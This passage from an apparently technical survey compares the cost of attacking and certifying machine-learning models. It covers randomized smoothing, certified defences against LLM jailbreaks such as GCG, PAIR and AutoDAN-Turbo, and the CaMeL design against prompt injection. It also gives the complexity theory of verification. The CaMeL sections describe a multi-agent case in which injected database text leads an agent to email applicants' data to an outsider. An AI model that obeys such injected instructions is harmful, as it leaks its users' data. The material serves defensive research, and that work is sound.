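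To estimate p, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to compute a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. If all n copies agree, that limit is 0.001^(1/n). The limit approaches 1 slowly as n grows, and large radii require p to be extremely close to 1. A radius of four noise levels requires a failure rate (1 − p) below about 1 in 32,000, and a radius of five requires about 1 in 3.5 million. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the number of samples needed is roughly 6.9 divided by the failure rate.

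For comparison, a gradient attack of 100 steps takes about as much compute as 300 forward passes, because each step takes about as much as three.

| Certified radius | Samples, if all agree | Cost relative to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 noise levels | 5,100 | 17 times |
| 4 noise levels | 218,000 | 730 times |
| 5 noise levels | 24 million | 80,000 times |

(Cohen and colleagues put the figure for four noise levels at about 100,000, but their own formula gives 218,000.)

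These ratios often understate how much compute an attack needs. The 300 passes are for an attack on the original network f. An attack on the smoothed classifier also has to average over noise, which brings the total to 30,000 passes with 100 noisy copies per step. Restarts add more. The transformer benchmark excludes images that were vulnerable to a 100-step attack with up to 1,000 restarts, which took as many as 300,000 passes for an image that survived. That is more than the certificate for four noise levels requires, and surviving the attack does not prove robustness.

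The defender can also get a larger radius by adding more noise, without taking more samples. This lowers accuracy, because f has to classify noisier pictures. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers labelled 67% of ordinary images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. Nobody can add normal noise to a word, so smoothing a language model requires other kinds of random change.

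*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses this certificate. It takes 10,000 samples per image, which limits the certified radius to about 3.2 times the noise level.

### How accurate are certifiable classifiers?

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six classifiers to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Given enough time, a verifier of this type either proves an image safe or finds an attack, so only the images on which it ran out of time are undecided. Adding these undecided images to the certified ones gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The table shows four of the six classifiers. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten categories, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200.

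| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

At 8/255, the network's robust accuracy is at most 1.3 percentage points higher than the verifier proved. The main drawback of certifiability there is that the network mislabels 43% of ordinary images. At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one on ordinary images and may be more robust, but its certified accuracy is lower because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images. Across all six networks, the verifier used almost 35 days of computing time on attempts that timed out without a result.

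Training methods are improving slowly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raises the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet by 0.37 percentage points on average. SortNet, which has a specialised design, still has higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the search by building the guarantee into the network. Every layer is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning it never increases the distance between two inputs, so the output can't move further than the image did. In a classifier with two labels, where the sign of a score f(x) decides between them, no change to the image smaller than |f(x)| in ℓ2 distance can change the label. A single forward pass therefore gives both the prediction and the certificate. With half a billion parameters and extra computer-generated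 training images, the network reaches 92.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

On ImageNet, a version with 2 billion parameters certifies 41.2% of images at the same radius, with an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. At radius 1, Hu and colleagues report 22.4% certified accuracy. Smoothing reached 37% at that radius in 2019, though on a sample of 500 images and with a small chance of error in each certificate. Networks that guarantee robustness with certainty in one pass therefore still certify fewer ImageNet images at this radius than smoothing, which takes 100,000 passes.

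*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, 2.1 points above the best earlier method in its comparison. Some of its other figures are harder to accept, such as 5.42% at radius 2 with a noise level of 0.25. Under the standard formula, certifying a radius eight times the noise level would take about 10^16 samples, all in agreement, so the figure must come from a different kind of certificate or be a mistake.

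### Training, certifying and running

*Training* is done once, and smoothing adds little work to it, since the developer can train an ordinary network on noisy images. Networks meant for exact verification need special training, and finding good settings is laborious. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses 300 trials per benchmark to compare methods fairly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) improves results by training the network to imitate one that already resists attacks, but this adds computation during training or verification. One pass through the ImageNet training set takes the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt 17.8 minutes on eight H100 processors. An earlier network of the same general type, with 51 million parameters, takes 5.3 minutes.

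The cost of *certifying* recurs with every image. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At a dollar an hour, an ImageNet certificate costs about three cents, in the same range as the gradient attacks on small language models. But certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take that card 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) demonstrates a faster version on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

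An exactly verified classifier still needs only one forward pass per image. A smoothed classifier has to classify many noisy copies of each image and take a vote. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per prediction, which took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, and had the classifier abstain when the vote was too close. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the classifier abstain often by pushing images close to the edge of their certified balls, where the label is still safe but the vote is nearly tied.

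Some smoothing systems also use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, so each vote takes more computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents an alternative that is 9 to 12 times faster on ImageNet, but the best diffusion systems still certify more images.

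## What guarantees exist for language models?

Certifying a ball around a picture makes sense because tiny changes to pixel values don't change what the picture shows. Distance between texts doesn't track meaning in the same way. Deleting the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and a paraphrase can replace every word and still ask for the same thing. A user can also hide a request in a role-play story many times its length, or spread it over ten messages that each look harmless.

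A proof that a model refuses every request for help with, say, a nerve agent needs a definition of those requests precise enough for a program to apply. The obvious candidate is another classifier's judgement, which can be wrong in the same ways as the model's. Published certificates therefore cover narrower sets, such as one harmful request plus up to twenty extra tokens. They also need a definition of failure, because a language model produces text, whereas an image classifier produces a label. Usually, a filter or a judge reduces each prompt or answer to a yes-or-no verdict.

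### Erasing what the attacker added

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request. Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels texts as harmful or safe:

1. The filter reads the whole prompt.
2. The procedure erases the last token and the filter reads what remains. It then does the same with the last two tokens erased, and so on up to a limit d.
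3. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

If the attacker appended at most d tokens to a request P, one of the shortened texts is P itself. So if the filter catches P on its own, the procedure also catches every such extension of P. With d = 20, this takes 21 filter calls and covers every suffix of up to 20 tokens, however the attacker found it.

The number of calls grows quickly if the extra tokens aren't confined to the end of the prompt. If they can be scattered throughout it, the procedure has to erase every possible combination. For up to three extra tokens in a 100-token prompt, that takes 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 calls.

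| Position of the added tokens | Limit | Filter calls for a 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered | 3 | 166,751 |
| Scattered | 20 | about 7 × 10^20 |

Kumar and colleagues used a small, fast classifier as the filter and needed 28 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor to cover six scattered tokens. At a dollar an hour, that costs 0.8 cents, which is less than a GCG attack on a small open model, but the defender pays it for every prompt.

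The guarantee is also limited by the filter's own accuracy. Llama 2, used as a filter, recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests that had no added tokens, so the certified accuracy is also 92%. DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, recognised all 120 harmful requests in its test set. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5% on similar requests.

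A filter that rejected every prompt would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the error rate on safe prompts matters as much. For suffixes, that error rate was 2% to 3%. Each extra call to the filter adds another chance of a false alarm. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a text, 21 calls would reject 2% of safe prompts and 166,751 calls would reject practically all of them. Kumar and colleagues largely avoided this by training DistilBERT on partly erased safe prompts.

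An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it by one token, or reword the request so that P never appears in the prompt. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested erase-and-check on Vicuna, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The defence stopped every GCG attack, but AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines jailbreak strategies written in ordinary language, still succeeded 37% of the time.

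### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to text. The method makes N copies of a prompt, replaces a random share of the characters in each copy, and sends them all to the model. A judge marks each answer as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns an answer from the majority. This works against the GCG attack because GCG's suffixes tend to fail when some of their characters change. Changing a tenth of the characters can bring the attack's success rate below 1%.

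The certificate assumes that the suffix is *k-unstable*, which means that the attack fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change. The probability α that one altered copy defeats the attack then depends on how many random changes land in the suffix, which is a matter of counting. If a tie counts as safe, the probability of a safe vote is

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over whole numbers t from N/2 to N

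Voting strengthens a defence only if it usually works on a single copy, and otherwise weakens it. If α is the probability that the defence works on a single copy, voting over ten copies gives a success rate of 99.4% when α is 0.8 and 37% when α is 0.4.

The smoothing theorem for images needs no assumption about the attack, because the defender measures the vote on the image itself. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack string fails once k or more of its characters are changed, but k depends on the string, which the attacker chooses. Taken literally, the assumption is also false for any model with two working suffixes of equal length that differ in k or more characters, because changing those characters turns the first suffix into the second.

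An attacker can break the assumption by writing a prompt that still works with typos, as ordinary sentences often do. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, the attack that rewords requests, on Vicuna and GPT-4. They also tried an adaptive version of GCG, which was no stronger than the ordinary one. But random character changes leave GCG without a gradient to follow, so they optimised the suffixes against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM. The test therefore provides little evidence about attackers who work on the defended model directly.

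Robey and colleagues point out that GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 per prompt. They conclude that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker. But the attacker can reuse the suffix, while the defender needs new queries for every prompt. At 20 queries per prompt, the defender's total equals the attacker's after 12,800 prompts.

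The defence also worsens answers to harmless prompts. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues suggest answering the unaltered prompt whenever at least one copy's answer passes the judge, and report that this restores usefulness with similar robustness. The robustness result is puzzling because the judge gives a refusal and a harmless answer the same mark. Under the rule as described, the model would therefore also answer a jailbreak whose altered copies it had refused.

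### Assuming that attacks usually fail

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success did not drop to zero at any particular k. It fell roughly exponentially and then levelled off. For GCG on Llama 2 with random character swaps, the fitted curve is

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's certificate, from November 2025, assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters of its suffix change. In their worked example, a company accepts an ε of 5%, which corresponds to k = 6 on the curve of attack success against characters changed. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random in each copy. At least six changes land in the suffix about 98% of the time, so the chance that a single copy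 defeats the attack, α, is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.93. They suggest ten copies for a 95% guarantee, although two are enough by their formula.

The weaker assumption is more believable, but it is still an assumption about the attack. Since the curve levels off at 1.3%, no value of k justifies a smaller ε. The measured success rate is also an average over many suffixes, whereas the certificate needs a value for the suffix the attacker sends. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive every alteration and the others survive none. The average is still 5%, but voting doesn't stop the suffixes that survive, and an attacker who tries one suffix after another will eventually find one. The certificate's threat model allows these repeated attempts, although it excludes attackers who can see the random changes or adapt during a single vote.

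### Hiding part of the prompt

In February 2026, Cheng, Yang and colleagues introduced Certified Semantic Smoothing in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. The method is meant to provide a guarantee without any assumption about the attack. The model judges several copies of the prompt, each with a random selection of the user's tokens hidden, and a vote over these judgments determines whether it refuses. Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model beforehand to judge prompts with parts missing.

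Suppose the user's text has L tokens, each copy shows n of them, and the attacker has replaced r. The probability that a copy shows none of the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(L − r, n) / C(L, n)

Those copies vote as they did before the attack. In the worst case, all the others, a share of 1 − ρ, switch from the winning side to the losing side. The winning side loses that share and the losing side gains it, so the original lead has to exceed 2(1 − ρ). Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and the algorithm that computes the radii require a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is too low by 1.

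The error invalidates the main result. The preferred setting shows the model 70% of the tokens in each copy, so a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. If the model complies with every copy that contains that token, the attacker wins the vote, even if the model refused every copy before the replacement. The table compares the reported radii, in tokens, with the largest radii that the proof supports when the original vote is unanimous. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

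| Tokens shown | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof supports | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

A valid version of this certificate would therefore cover one replaced token with a moderate loss of accuracy, or a handful with a loss that makes the model nearly useless. Each certificate also takes 100,000 model calls. The theorem applies only to replaced tokens, while GCG adds twenty new ones.

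The measured attack results do not depend on the theorem. At the 70% setting, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and accuracy on harmless prompts fell from 96.5% to 94.1%. However, Cheng and colleagues used standard attacks and describe none designed to overcome token hiding.

### Repairing the altered copies

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, which damages each copy of the prompt as SmoothLLM does, then repairs it by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, translating or summarising. Because the model receives readable text, it loses less of its usefulness than with SmoothLLM. A small policy network can choose the repair for each prompt.

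The guarantee concerns the vote. If the model refuses each repaired copy with probability α, the vote comes out as a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For a 95% guarantee with ten copies, the refusal rate on single copies, α, has to be at least 89%. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial formula requires only about 70%. Under the theorem, a high refusal rate on single copies implies a higher one for the vote, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a high α. To connect α with the amount of damage, Lin and colleagues assume that refusals rise at least in proportion to it. They call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast something can change, so it can't guarantee that refusals rise at all.

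The tests applied several defences to the same models. The table shows the results for Vicuna. The first four columns give attack success rates, and the last gives accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions. In the last row, the policy network chooses the repairs.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
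| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

Repairing the copies recovers nearly all the lost usefulness, but it takes time. A reply with ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for an undefended model. With two copies it took 1.6 seconds, and GCG still succeeded at most 1% of the time on Llama 2. AutoDAN-Turbo's 38% success rate also shows that an attacker can break the assumption, because α must be far below 89% for prompts that regularly get through the vote.

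### Guarantees from the surrounding system

Another approach leaves the model unverified and restricts what the software around it does with the model's output. It applies to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a database. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates that material from the decisions about what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe three parts:

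- A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. It never sees the untrusted material.
- A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes that material, for example by summarising it.
- An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks security policies before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks the system to email a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants. The program reads the database, has the quarantined model write the summary and sends it to Julie. If an applicant's record contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider, it may well fool the quarantined model. But the program has no step that sends an email to anyone else, and nothing in the database can add one.

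CaMeL guarantees *control-flow integrity*, so no injected text, whatever its length or wording, can add a step to the program. More computing power therefore doesn't help an attacker find wording that will. CaMeL avoids the specification problem because it sorts text by its source, which software can record, rather than by its meaning.

Injected text can still change the values that the program handles. If the program looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and writes to him, an attacker who posts in the channel may be able to supply a different address. Preventing this requires a policy that someone has to write, such as one that forbids sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove much about where data can flow.

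A program of about fifty lines is far easier to verify than a network with billions of parameters. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a standard verification tool, to test every path before the program runs. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the privileged model can try to repair the program. The translation is conservative about loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program.

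### What the restriction costs

The privileged model has to plan without seeing any results, so CaMeL fails some tasks that an ordinary agent would complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results as nearly complete protection with comparable task performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance on 112 industrial tasks for several cooperating agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They tested CaMeL without policies on data flow, and such policies could block further tasks.

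They also found that the guarantee for a single agent does not extend to groups of agents. In their demonstration, one agent read a database and passed the contents to a coordinating agent, which put a summary into its instructions to a third agent. The third agent treated those instructions as coming from its user, so an injection in the database reached its privileged model as trusted text. The third agent then emailed the applicants' data to an outsider, even though all three agents ran CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average.

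On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. That last result is weaker evidence than the proof, because no injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the benchmark's attacks cannot be very demanding.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could also steer the agent into an unwanted branch, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie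 notice. Policies help little here because a click at a given position has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to.

Foerster and colleagues also describe FIDES, a related design that plans one action at a time but hides the tools' output from the planner. Both designs have trouble with tasks where the untrusted material specifies what to do, such as a request to carry out the instructions in an email. The agent can complete such a task only by obeying the email, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

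None of these designs prevents a user from seeking harmful information. Nikolaou and colleagues describe CaMeL's threat model as trusting the user's prompt. When a user asks how to make a weapon, the system treats the request as a trusted instruction, and the program may be a single step that queries a model for the answer. The text of that answer is harmful, and producing it requires no forbidden tool call. A policy could block the answer only if it were first recognised as dangerous, which again requires a judgement about meaning from a model or filter that has no certificate.

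## Is verification inherently harder than attack?

An attacker needs to find only one input that makes the model fail, while a defender has to rule out every such input. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they require, can show whether defence therefore inherently takes more resources than attack. The answer depends on whether the defender is checking a finished model or trying to build a robust one.

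### Exists, for all, and exists such that for all

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Computing a neural network's output for an image is in P.

The class NP contains yes-or-no questions of the form "does an x exist such that ...?", where x is short and a computer can check any proposed x in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether a formula that joins true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT has a setting of the variables that makes it true. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of three variables or their negations. A computer can check a proposed setting quickly but may need a long search to find one that makes the formula true.

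The class coNP contains the matching "for all" questions, such as whether a formula is false under every setting of its variables. A single counterexample disproves such a claim, but no known proof method guarantees a short proof when the claim is true.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂, is one step above NP and coNP. It contains questions of the form "does an x exist such that for all y ...?", such as whether you can fix some of a formula's variables so that it stays true whatever values the others take. Even checking a proposed x is a coNP problem. Most complexity theorists believe that P, NP, coNP and Σ₂ are all different, but nobody has proved it.

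A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

### Attacking, certifying and training

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) place three tasks in these classes. They consider a ReLU classifier f with parameters θ and images x′ within a set distance of an image x.

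| Task | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | ∃x′: f(x′) ≠ f(x)? | NP-complete |
| Certify | ∀x′: f(x′) = f(x)? | coNP-complete |
| Find robust parameters | ∃θ ∀x′: f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x)? | Σ₂-complete |

Attacking is in NP because anyone can check an adversarial image by running the network on it. To show that it is also NP-hard, Marro and Lombardi turn a Boolean formula into a network. A simplified construction works like this:

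1. The image has one pixel per variable, with values from 0 to 1. Two ReLUs per pixel form a steep ramp that turns every value up to 0.5 into 0 (false) and every higher value into 1 (true). This is possible because pixels have limited precision, so there is a smallest step above 0.5.
2. For a clause such as "a or b or not c", the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
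3. With m clauses, the network adds up their values and computes ReLU(sum − (m − 1)), which is 1 only if every clause is true. This number decides the label.

The starting image has every pixel at 0.5, which represents "all variables false". If that setting satisfies the formula, no search is needed. Otherwise, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can reach every setting, so an adversarial image exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Encoding a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses takes only 601 ReLUs. A polynomial-time method that always found an adversarial image when one exists would therefore prove that P = NP.

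Attack is therefore also hard in the worst case, even though attacks on real models often cost a few cents. Any algorithm that decides whether an attack exists can decide whether the model is robust in the same time, by reversing its answer. The difference between NP and coNP is in how easily a "yes" answer can be checked. Anyone can check a successful attack by running the image through the model once, but a proof of robustness may have to be extremely long, unless NP = coNP.

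For a fixed model, the practical gap between attack and verification comes mostly from the attacker being able to stop at the first success. Suppose a search covers a million cases, and 99 of them contain an adversarial image. An attacker who tries them in random order will need about 10,000 tries on average. If no case contains an adversarial image, an attacker who wants to be certain must check all million, as the defender must. But attackers seldom need certainty, and can give up on one image and try another. The winner of the 2026 verification competition showed the same pattern on one set of image classifiers, finding counterexamples far faster than it completed proofs.

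Marro and Lombardi prove that building a robust network is Σ₂-complete, even if the network has to be robust on only one image. The developer has to choose parameters that work whatever values the pixels take. If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, as is usually conjectured, a developer could not always find such parameters in polynomial time, even with a machine that answered every NP question instantly.

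This result needs some restriction on the parameters, because a network whose weights are all zero gives every image the same label, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. Marro and Lombardi's definition includes a rule for which parameters are valid. In practice, the most important restriction is that the network must also be accurate.

### Turning the asymmetry around

A developer doesn't have to put all the robustness into the parameters. Marro and Lombardi's proof-of-concept defence, Counter-Attack, checks each image as it arrives:

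1. It classifies the image.
2. It runs an exact attack on the image, looking for another one within distance ε that gets a different label.
3. If the attack succeeds, it flags the image for rejection or for a slower check, perhaps by a person. Otherwise it returns the label.

Suppose an attacker changes an image x into x′, less than ε away, and the label changes. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different label, so the exact attack on x′ will find x or another such image, and Counter-Attack will flag x′.

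An attacker who can make changes larger than ε may still succeed, but only by finding a wrongly labelled image whose whole surrounding ball has the same wrong label. This is another "exists such that for all" question, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂-complete. Running the defence is only NP-hard, so the attacker now has the harder problem. They also show that the gap between running a classifier and attacking it can't exceed one level of the polynomial hierarchy, so a classifier that runs in polynomial time can't be Σ₂-hard to attack unless the hierarchy collapses.

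Three problems limit the reversal's practical use. An attacker who may make changes much larger than ε can move an image far past the boundary between two labels, which Marro and Lombardi expect to be easy. Counter-Attack also flags any unaltered image that lies close to a boundary, so it works well only for a network that is already fairly robust. Finally, the defender has to run an exact attack on every image, so users would have to wait up to the verification tools' time limits, which are 100 seconds or more.

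Marro and Lombardi therefore tested whether ordinary heuristic attacks could replace the exact one. They trained small image classifiers, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For over 2,200 images from each collection, they ran six standard attacks plus random noise, recorded the nearest adversarial image found, and compared its distance from the original with the true minimum from an exact solver.

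| Attack settings | Average over-estimate, MNIST | Average over-estimate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Faster | 4.65% | 2.04% |

The exact solver, the strong attacks and some test runs together took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. The faster attacks took about eight hours on a single desktop computer with a six-core processor and a graphics card. A straight line also predicted the true distance from the estimated one almost perfectly (an average R² of 0.99 or more), so a defender could correct for the typical error.

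However, a heuristic attack that misses the nearest adversarial image makes the network look more robust than it is, and a correction based on averages doesn't help with an image on which every attack misses badly. The comparison also leaves out the 12% of MNIST and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver did not find the exact minimum, and nobody knows how close the attacks came to the minimum on those. Marro and Lombardi caution that the results may not hold for other data or other defended models.

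### What the refuted hypothesis had supported

NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time method works on every network, unless P = NP. But verification might still be manageable for networks with few inputs, a possibility that Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer of n neurons divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each. A brute-force verifier checks the regions one at a time. With d inputs, the number of regions grows roughly as n^d. A hundred neurons can produce at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, but about 2 × 10^13 with ten.

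A better algorithm might take f(d) × N^c steps, where N is the length of the network's description, c is a constant and f can be any function. The number of inputs, d, could still make verification slow, but the power of N would no longer depend on it. Problems with such algorithms are called *fixed-parameter tractable* and form the class FPT. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[1]-hard in d, where W[1] is a class that most theorists believe to be larger than FPT. If those theorists are right, no such algorithm exists for verification.

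The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph with points in k colours, some of them joined by lines, contains k points, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. Froese and colleagues build a network with one input per colour, whose value picks a point of that colour. Some neurons add 1 to the output for each input that matches a real point, and others add 1 for each pair of chosen points with a line between them. With four colours, there are four inputs and six pairs, so the output can reach 10 if such a group exists and otherwise never exceeds 9. Since the network has only k inputs, a verifier that was fast on networks with few inputs would also be fast at finding small groups.

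They also derived a more precise limit from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. If ETH is true, no verifier can run in f(d) × N^o(d) steps, where o(d) is any function that grows more slowly than d, so brute force is essentially optimal.

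But ETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof with a version for Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that is polynomial except for the factor

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

which eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation that an internal Claude model found independently, also with a Lean version. Simpler proofs soon followed, including one that Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported in late November.

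The refutation affects the three conclusions about verification differently.

| Conclusion | Assumption behind it | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier takes polynomial time on every network | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| No verifier takes f(d) × N^c steps | FPT ≠ W[1] | Still open, but ETH no longer supports it |
| No verifier takes f(d) × N^o(d) steps | ETH | No longer supported |

The proofs of NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness translate one problem into another and do not use ETH, so both theorems still hold. W[1]-hardness is evidence against a fast algorithm only if FPT and W[1] differ. ETH implies that they do, so its refutation removes one reason for believing this but doesn't prove that the two classes are equal.

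Only the claim that brute force is essentially optimal depended directly on ETH. An algorithm that takes n^√d steps, for instance, would have contradicted ETH but not the W[1]-hardness result, because its exponent still grows with d. For 10,000 neurons and 16 inputs, n^√d is 10^16 and n^d is 10^64. Such an algorithm is now conceivable, but there is no need to expect one, because the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false, as Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity.

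The new 3-SAT algorithm does not provide a faster verifier either. Its improvement over exhaustive search is tiny at any realistic size. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the exponent in the formula is still n at 65,536 variables and falls to half of n only at about 10^77 variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical satisfiability solvers.

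Translating another problem into 3-SAT usually adds variables, which can cancel even that improvement. The refutation gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem for this reason, and writing out a network's arithmetic would also take many extra variables. The refutation has a more general consequence for any problem whose solutions a machine can check in T steps, but the search time is then almost exponential in T. For a neural network, T is the length of a forward pass, which is normally far larger than the number of bits in the input, so trying every input would be quicker.

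### Filters with less computing power than the model

The results so far are about verifiers that can inspect the whole network. Many developers also put a separate filter in front of a language model, and they usually make it much smaller than the model to save money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that for some models no such filter can work.

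Their proof uses *time-lock puzzles*. The maker of such a puzzle can produce it quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of time to solve it, even with many processors. In the classic version, the solver must repeatedly square a number, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. The security assumption is that everyone else must do the squarings one after another.

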